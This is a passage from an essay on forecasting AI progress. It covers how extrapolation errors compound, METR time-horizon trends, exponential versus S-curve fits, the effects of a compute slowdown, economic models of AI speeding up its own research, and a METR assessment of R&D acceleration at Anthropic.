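| 5 years | 2.9 K | 42% | 4.2 K | 71% |
| 10 years | 4.9 K | 59% | 7.7 K | 83% |

In this model, testing more AI systems from the same two years would not make the estimated growth rate more certain. The estimate is the average yearly change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. Extra systems help average out measurement error and estimate K, but only a longer record reduces the error that past shocks cause in the estimated rate.

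A longer record helps only if the process has stayed the same. Technology costs apparently met that condition, since Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from four years to sixteen. Anyone who believes AI progress changed pace in 2024 has to discard most of the record and accept a larger error.

### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made only from data available at a past date. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They used each six-year run of data to forecast the cost in every later year, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

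The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every lead time. A forecaster who uses the simple formula should therefore widen the typical error by about 40%. The errors seem to be larger because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond added this correlation, the model matched the errors over almost the whole twenty years.

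Their forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with a long record. The price had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, with a K of 0.15. Continuing that trend from 2013 gives a 2030 price of less than a fifth of the 2013 price. The corrected formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.8 in either direction, and about a 5% chance that panels would be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013.

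The hindcasts are good evidence for how errors grow, but they probably overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full records, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones would keep improving. The technologies they dropped include nuclear power, whose cost rose. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at lead times beyond eleven years.

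AI is also improving faster than any technology in the data. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, so K for AI may be large too.

Using more information about a technology does not necessarily solve the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied the same kind of hindcast to models in which costs fall as total production rises. The hindcasts assumed that future production was known, but a real forecaster would have to forecast production too, which would add more error.

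### Effective compute ten years ahead

Genewein and colleagues warn of compounding errors in their three yearly factors for effective compute, but do not say how large the errors are. Suppose one standard deviation is an error of 1.05 times in either direction for hardware, 1.2 times for spending and 1.5 times for algorithms. These sizes are assumptions, with smaller errors assigned to the more reliable estimates.

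If the errors are independent, we combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms:

√(0.049² + 0.182² + 0.405²) = 0.447, which is a factor of 1.56 a year

At the central estimate of 11.25-fold growth a year, effective compute after ten years would be about 32 billion times today's. If the same error recurs every year, the logarithm of the error grows tenfold to 4.47, which is a factor of about 88, and the one-standard-deviation range runs from about 370 million to 2.8 trillion times today's compute. If each year's error is independent, the logarithm grows only by a factor of √10, to 1.41, which is a factor of about 4, and the range runs from about 8 billion to 130 billion.

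The ten-year error is probably much closer to 88-fold than to 4-fold. Investment may well rise above trend one year and fall below it the next. But if researchers have measured algorithmic progress as threefold a year when it is really twofold, the forecast will be wrong by the same factor every year. If the error in spending is independent each year and the errors in the other two factors persist, the ten-year error is still about 62-fold.

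Uncertainty about algorithmic progress accounts for 82% of the combined variance. Perfect knowledge of hardware and spending would reduce the combined error only from 88-fold to about 58-fold. Halving the logarithm of the algorithmic error would reduce the combined error to about 16-fold. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on algorithmic progress.

Treating the errors as independent may understate the combined error. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a fall in spending could slow both factors at once. If all three errors always went in the same direction, they would multiply to a factor of 1.89 a year, or about 580 after ten years.

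### Why dates are easier to forecast than levels

As with the rival estimates of algorithmic progress, the error is less serious when the question is about a date. Suppose a milestone needs 32 billion times today's effective compute, which the central forecast reaches in ten years. If growth is one standard deviation faster every year, the milestone arrives after 8.4 years. If it is one standard deviation slower, it arrives after 12.3 years. An 88-fold error in either direction, a range of about four orders of magnitude in effective compute, therefore shifts the date by about two years.

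The difference comes from how the growth rate enters each calculation. We calculate a level by multiplying the rate by the lead time and taking the exponential, so even a small error in the rate can produce an enormous error in the level. We calculate a date by dividing the distance to the milestone by the rate, so a 10% error in the rate moves the date by about 10% of the lead time.

Time horizons show the same contrast. METR's doubling times of 89 and 197 days, from the trends since 2024 and since 2019, give very different levels:

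| Years ahead | Growth at 197 days | Growth at 89 days | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 17-fold | about 5 |
| 3 | 47-fold | 5,100-fold | about 110 |
| 5 | 610-fold | 1.5 million-fold | about 2,400 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take only five doublings, or 1.2 years at the faster rate and 2.7 years at the slower one. Both dates fall before 2030, so someone who has to decide by then doesn't need to know which rate is right. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take 2.1 or 4.6 years, so the gap between the two dates grows from a year and a half to two and a half years.

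An error in today's level matters much less than an error in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month time horizon is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true time horizon is half as long, that date comes 0.6 years later, whereas if the true doubling time is twice as long, it comes 4.8 years later.

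Forecasts of dates have weaknesses of their own. The requirement for a milestone like transformative AI could easily be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. That adds ten doublings of uncertainty, or between 2.4 and 5.4 years at METR's two rates. Dates are also very sensitive to slow growth, since halving the growth rate doubles the wait, and if growth stops too early, the milestone is never reached.

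### METR's forecast of month-long tasks

METR published a forecast of this kind in 2025, in which Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a time horizon of one month (167 working hours). They chose one month partly because new employees start to become productive after about that long, so an AI system with that time horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does. The forecast covers only software tasks.

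The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, although its introduction puts the end at mid-2031.

Kwa and colleagues tested how sensitive the date was by randomly changing their data 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculating the date each time. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the AI models, multiplied the human completion times by random factors, and varied the weights and settings of the statistical fit. The interval was so narrow because few of these variations gave a doubling time much longer than eight months. The choice of period mattered more. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, but they had little confidence in that result because it rested on seven models.

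Kwa and colleagues also say that most of their uncertainty lies outside the interval, in possible changes to the trend and in whether results on test tasks carry over to real work. Farmer and Lafond's argument gives another reason to think the interval is too narrow. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which treats each model's distance from the line as temporary, whereas shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model are permanent and build up. The starting points also differ, because the fitted line passes below o3, the leading model at the time, and extending it assumes that o3's lead over the line will disappear. Starting from o3's actual time horizon of 110 minutes, with the same doubling time of 207 days, gives a date around the end of 2028, about half a year earlier.

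Time horizons then grew faster than the forecast. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the measure's limitations that they rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, whereas a doubling time of 207 days would have given a factor of 2.5. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives a one-month time horizon in early 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days and in mid-2028 with one of 197 days. Even the later date is at the early edge of METR's interval. METR's March correction would delay either date by only one or two months.

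It may be hard to tell when the milestone arrives. METR (2026) warned in March that results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approach the limit of its tasks. The 16-hour limit it gave in May is 3.4 doublings short of a month. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, but METR would need many tasks about a month long to score the 2025 forecast properly.

Naam reports that the time horizon for real tasks at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's plot imply. This is the strongest evidence that the forecast may be too optimistic about real work. A constant gap between tests and real work would not matter much. If AI could handle real tasks only a tenth as long as test tasks, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or between 0.8 and 1.8 years. But if real-world time horizons also grow more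 slowly, the gap widens every year and the delay keeps growing. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a growth rate, though they are the right kind of data to collect.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

All these calculations assume that growth stays exponential. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which looks exponential at first, stops getting steeper at its inflection point, and then flattens towards a ceiling.

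Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data on fifteen leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They aim to show that a plateau fits the data about as well as continued exponential growth, and that forecasts of exponential growth are therefore fragile. They do not claim to have shown that AI progress is levelling off.

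They also offer an explanation for the plateau. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, and each follows its own S-curve. Basic ability levelled off when larger models became too expensive, with an inflection point in November 2024. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, and rapid gains in reasoning kept the time horizon growing. New technologies often improve fastest just after their introduction, so reasoning should level off too. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. After that, growth continues only if someone makes another breakthrough of similar size.

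The fit is weaker evidence than this explanation, for reasons Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the S-curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimised the squared error in the logarithm of the time horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on a two-hour time horizon is 12 minutes, while GPT-2's entire time horizon was two seconds. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR never tried to minimise that quantity. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters instead of two, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they used to fit it.

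The S-curve also implies a very low ceiling, because a curve of this type reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. In June 2025 the leading time horizon was between o3's 110 minutes and the 137 minutes of GPT-5, released that August, so the curve would level off at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the fifteen models, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, or about 256 minutes if the March correction lowered it by the full 20%. METR measured it on a revised set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the ceiling was already in doubt when the paper appeared.

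Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* mainly replies that the next model released after the analysis was far above the curve. It argues that although every exponential eventually flattens, people are bad at guessing when. Year after year, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing. United Nations forecasters likewise kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling.

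One model above the curve is strong evidence against an inflection point in June 2025 but weak evidence against S-curves with higher ceilings. It doesn't rule out the two-part model either, because that model's forecasts differ noticeably from METR's only after about July 2026. The continued exponential growth in METR's November update is evidence against the two-part model, at least for tasks that a computer can check, but a few months is a short time to test a forecast of gradual flattening. *Position*, the later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a more confident title, which says AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate such forecasts.

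Epoch AI used a fairer test, fitting several curves to part of the data and checking which best predicted the rest. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, including METR's time horizon. This makes it less likely that a slowdown had already begun, but no test on past data can rule out a later one.

Kwa and colleagues declined to fit an S-curve because its early part looks just like an exponential. At a tenth of its ceiling, a quantity is only about 10% below where exponential growth would have taken it. Nobody would notice that gap, since the uncertainty in a single model's time horizon can be a factor of two. At half the ceiling, the quantity is half what exponential growth would have produced, but by then the growth rate has also halved. With an initial doubling time of four months, going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes about thirteen months. A forecaster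 who relies on the curve alone would therefore have at most about a year's warning.

In a May 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten recommends using Lindy's law when there is no better model of what causes a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the current trend in AI began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The same formula gives 42% within five years and 59% within ten. These figures depend heavily on when the trend began. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a new trend, it was only about two years old at the time of the post, and the chance that it ends within two years is 50%.

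Both sides accept that long periods of growth can be a series of S-curves. Astral Codex Ten's example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to fund the next. They disagree about whether to assume another breakthrough when none is in sight. Past AI breakthroughs came often enough that assuming none in the next two or three years seems too pessimistic. A ten-year forecast depends on several breakthroughs, and the past seven years are weak evidence of whether they will arrive.

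### If growth in computing power slows

Growth in computing power, one cause of AI progress that outsiders can track, may slow because of cost. The computing power used to train leading language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that many more such increases are possible within five years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, so the growth rates are related by

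growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which need computing power, E. The model sets its yearly growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. A larger λ means that extra experiments yield more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find faster. If E grows steadily, A catches up until the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. From then on, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as computing power for experiments. If companies also keep dividing their computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions, the result is

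growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing power

Time horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. Halving the growth of computing power would then halve the growth of time horizons, or reduce it by about 45% if the model includes human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which means time horizons grow about 0.9 times as fast as computing power.

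As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in computing power. Across about four orders of magnitude, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not regard evidence from two families as decisive.

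They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at a 50% success rate, and by seven years at an 80% success rate. Harder milestones slip further because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen, a milestone one doubling past the slowdown arrives seven months late, and one six doublings past it arrives three and a half years late.

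Much depends on whether algorithms would keep improving if computing power grew more slowly. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If spending stayed flat, hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, and training algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. Its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would be 62% of what it is now. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress would slow down too, and the growth rate of time horizons would fall to 31% of its current value. A doubling time of 197 days would lengthen to about 320 days in the first case and 640 in the second.

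The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, growth in computing power should have sped up too, but the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown at a fairly steady fourfold a year. New training methods probably explain part of the difference, and the model does not account for them separately. It also excludes the possibility that AI does enough research to speed up algorithmic progress without extra hardware.

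A slowdown in 2028 would now do less to delay the nearest milestone, a one-month time horizon at 50% success. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, both of METR's growth rates reach it by mid-2028, before most of the slowdown. Time horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, so at the slower rate they would not reach one month until late 2029. The slowdown would have its full effect on that milestone and on any that requires even longer tasks.

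## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts described so far assume that people do the AI research. Once AI systems do part of it, better systems can speed up the work that produces the next ones. Growth speeds up if this loop, known as research feedback, outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements, and slows if it doesn't.

### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

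dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, c is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves. The equation has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues used for a compute slowdown, with φ in place of 1 − β. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, constant effort produces exponential growth, but if φ is below 1, steady growth requires more effort every year. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

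Now suppose that AI does all the research. A system that needs half as much computing power can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so research effort rises in proportion to capability, x (measured here as effective compute). Replacing both R and A with x gives

dx/dt = k × x^(1+ε), where ε = λ + φ − 1

The growth rate, dx/dt divided by x, is k × x^ε, where ε is the feedback exponent. If ε is zero, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially. As x rises, the growth rate increases if ε is positive and decreases if ε is negative.

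Researchers such as Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth usually work with a different number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, growth accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles effort.

The two numbers are related by ε = (1 − φ)(r − 1), so if φ is below 1, either one is enough to tell whether growth speeds up. But a forecaster who knows only r cannot work out when the acceleration will become noticeable, because its pace also depends on φ. An r of 1.2 gives an ε of 0.1 if φ is 0.5, but only 0.02 if φ is 0.9.

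Rapid growth may come from a large k, so it is not evidence of feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles, and below 1 its effects die away. In the simplest version, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing this number.

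The same paper shows that each improvement can lead to more than one further improvement across all AI companies, even if it leads to less than one within the company that made it. For example, suppose each improvement at any of four companies leads, on average, to 0.4 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the other three. The total is 1.15, but someone who studied a single company would see only the 0.4.

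### Three growth paths that start alike

If x is 1 today, then after t years the equation gives

x = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε)

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so k is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.303. The table shows the factor by which x has grown for three values of ε. If φ is 0.5, these correspond to r values of 0.8, 1 and 1.2.

| Years ahead | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = +0.1 |
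|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 44 | 100 | 480 |
| 3 | 190 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 680 | 10,000 | about 100 billion |
| 4.34 | about 1,000 | about 22,000 | infinite |

These paths are hard to distinguish with only one year of data. The earlier example of compounding errors assumed that a year's growth in effective compute would typically be off by a factor of 1.56, and after one year the other two paths are both within that factor of the middle one. Constant growth of 14-fold a year would also fit the first year of the accelerating path perfectly. After two years, an error that repeats each year reaches a factor of 2.4. By then the accelerating path differs from the middle one by well over that factor, but the slowing path is still within it.

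Doubling times don't help much in telling the three paths apart. All three start with a doubling time of 110 days. After a year it is 85 days on the accelerating path and 135 on the slowing one. METR's estimates range from 89 to 197 days depending only on the first year of data used, which is a wider gap than the one we need to detect. At an ε of 0.1, x has to rise about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles. Training methods and budgets will also change during that rise, and either could change the growth rate without any feedback.

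The accelerating path is hyperbolic, and x becomes infinite after 1/(εk) years. With ε at 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and x becomes infinite after 4.3 years. Halving ε to 0.05 lengthens that to 8.7 years, and doubling it to 0.2 shortens it to 2.2. The time depends just as much on the starting growth rate. If companies stopped adding hardware and only algorithms improved, starting at threefold a year, x would become infinite after 9.1 years with ε at 0.1.

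The model cannot describe what happens on the date when it reaches infinity, and it has usually failed before then. After four years on the accelerating path, x doubles every nine days, which is less time than a large training run takes. Genewein and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research is done by AI, as a modest step that could greatly improve forecasts.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a small METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year at the time of the study and feedback caused the whole speed-up, tripling the rate by the start of 2029 would require an ε of about 0.09. Both groups therefore thought something like the right-hand column was possible but unlikely.

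A ceiling on efficiency can remove the acceleration. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, slows software efficiency growth as efficiency approaches a maximum. Halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale, growth is half as fast as it would otherwise be. The default maximum is 10,000 times the efficiency at the start of 2025, but users can choose anything from 50 times to 100 million times.

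If we add this brake to the feedback equation, growth accelerates at the start only if ε is greater than 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the maximum. This threshold is 0.11 with the default maximum, so software growth at an ε of 0.1 would slow down from the first day. The threshold is 0.26 with a maximum of 50 and 0.05 with a maximum of 100 million. Even with a maximum of 100 million, an ε of 0.1 would raise the growth rate by only about 26% before the rate began to fall. The forecast therefore depends on how much better algorithms could get, which is even harder to measure than ε.

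### Estimates of r

When algorithmic efficiency grows steadily, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which puts r at the borderline value of 1. Whitfill and colleagues' ratio of 0.95 is also an estimate of r, just below the borderline.

The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between those two figures. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for improvements to the whole training process. If effort triples each year, these imply an r of 0.4 and 2.1. Growth in effort is uncertain too. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled,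 r would be 1.6.

Effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, dividing recent algorithmic progress by an older growth rate of effort would overestimate r. All these estimates come from research led by people, so a forecaster who applies them to AI researchers assumes that AI effort has the same returns.

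For hardware, r seems to be far above 1. *GATE* uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for research labour, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. *GATE* also assumes that doubling spending increases labour by much less than double, which cuts the return on spending to about 1.8. Feedback through hardware is also slow. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, and better designs improve only new chips, whereas a better algorithm can be used on every chip already running.

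### Does research run out of computing power?

AI can supply more researchers without supplying more chips. AI companies usually have to train models to test an idea, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If every idea needs an experiment, a million extra AI researchers may end up waiting for the same chips.

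How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour counts for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds. This roughly matches an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. The table shows what happens if AI supplies a hundred times as much labour while the chips stay the same.

| How well labour replaces experiments | Increase in research effort |
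|---|---|
| Perfectly | 34-fold |
| Moderately (elasticity of substitution 1) | 4.6-fold |
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.5-fold |
| Not at all | none |

In the "poorly" row, even unlimited labour could not raise research effort more than 1.5-fold. In the "moderately" row, effort rises only with the cube root of capability. With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, this lowers ε from +0.1 to −0.3 and turns acceleration into a marked slowdown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the true elasticity from changes in prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

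The best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, then both labour and experiments grow in proportion to capability, and ε returns to +0.1. AI might also learn to choose better experiments and so need fewer. But the first argument works only if useful experiments stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the newest ones, experiments will grow and use up the compute saved. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

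Computing power for the final training run could also be a bottleneck. A study led by Hans Gundlach found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help little until training runs get bigger. In an extreme case, a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep discovering better algorithms and get almost no benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

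AI may also be good at only some parts of the research. Suppose that training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that part to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. The speedup is therefore temporary unless AI learns to improve the other part. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

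In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors wrote that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could answer part of the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A much cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

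### Three models of the feedback

Three published models account for AI speeding up AI research, each in a different way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has updated it since.

| Model | How AI speeds up AI progress | What the model produces | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | AI takes over coding, then the choice of experiments | Dates of milestones | The skill needed to automate coding, then how fast AI's research judgement improves |
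| *GATE* | Automation raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research | Growth of the economy and of AI | How much more effective compute full automation needs than early automation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | More capable AI adds directly to research effort | A test of whether growth accelerates by itself | How much each gain in capability adds to research effort |

The AI Futures Model extends METR's time horizons to the point where an AI system fully automates coding. A tenfold error in the time horizon this requires moves the date by 0.8 to 1.8 years, as with the gap between test tasks and real work. After that, limited computing power for experiments reduces the value of extra coding, and progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Progress accelerates even on fixed hardware if AI's research taste improves quickly enough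 to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but the acceleration fades if taste improves slightly too slowly. The range of dates for a superhuman AI researcher is therefore likely to be much wider than the range for automated coding.

In *GATE*, investment buys effective compute, which automates more work, and the extra output funds more investment. Research depends on total spending, so this feedback loop works even if AI does no research itself. The share of work that AI can automate starts to rise at one level of effective compute and reaches 100% at a higher level. The distance between these levels in powers of ten, called the FLOP gap, largely determines how fast automation happens. If the effective compute of the largest model grows tenfold a year, automation takes three years from start to finish with a FLOP gap of three and eight years with a gap of eight.

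With its default settings, Epoch AI's model produces world economic growth of 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, compared with about 3% a year in the model's starting data. The figure is so high partly because the model assumes that a planner chooses how much to invest and knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the model makes some unrealistic predictions because it assumes AI can replace human labour in every task without extra equipment such as robots. With more cautious settings, in which investors are uncertain and workers can't easily change jobs, Epoch AI still gets 12% growth by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks. These figures are not Epoch AI's forecasts, and the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns, according to its documentation. A forecaster can use the model to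 see how investment and automation reinforce each other, but should not rely on it for dates.

The model of Cunningham and colleagues gives no dates at all. It tests for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers, and growth passes the test if the product is above 1:

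r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

The paper measures capability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the feedback is strong enough when those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

The paper estimates the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops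 are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

The 9% figure is probably too high. The engineers were estimating their own productivity, and people are only one input to research. A 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4% per point. The paper also gives a formula based on the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI. With the most favourable published value for the formula's other input, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. There are no data on this share, but it is probably still low.

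The 9% could also be too low for today's models, because it is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the last eight of the 16 points produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Nobody knows how the gain was spread.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. The next table assumes that research effort triples each year, as the paper does.

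| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, the same 9% would pass the test. The paper's conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore depends on which published growth rate one accepts and on a survey of engineers at one company. The METR note describes its calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. This model is still the most useful of the three for forecasting now, because AI companies could measure and publish all of its inputs.

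## Checking whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic let outsiders from METR examine much of the data needed to tell whether research feedback has begun. The METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup.

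### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, figures on how much code teams produced, and forecasts for a future model. METR staff also held about fifteen interviews, having agreed beforehand to leave out some sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data altogether. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

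The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

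thezvi infers that the case METR could not publish is stronger than the one it could. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. The missing pages could contain reasons for doubt as well.

### A steeper line on one index

Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

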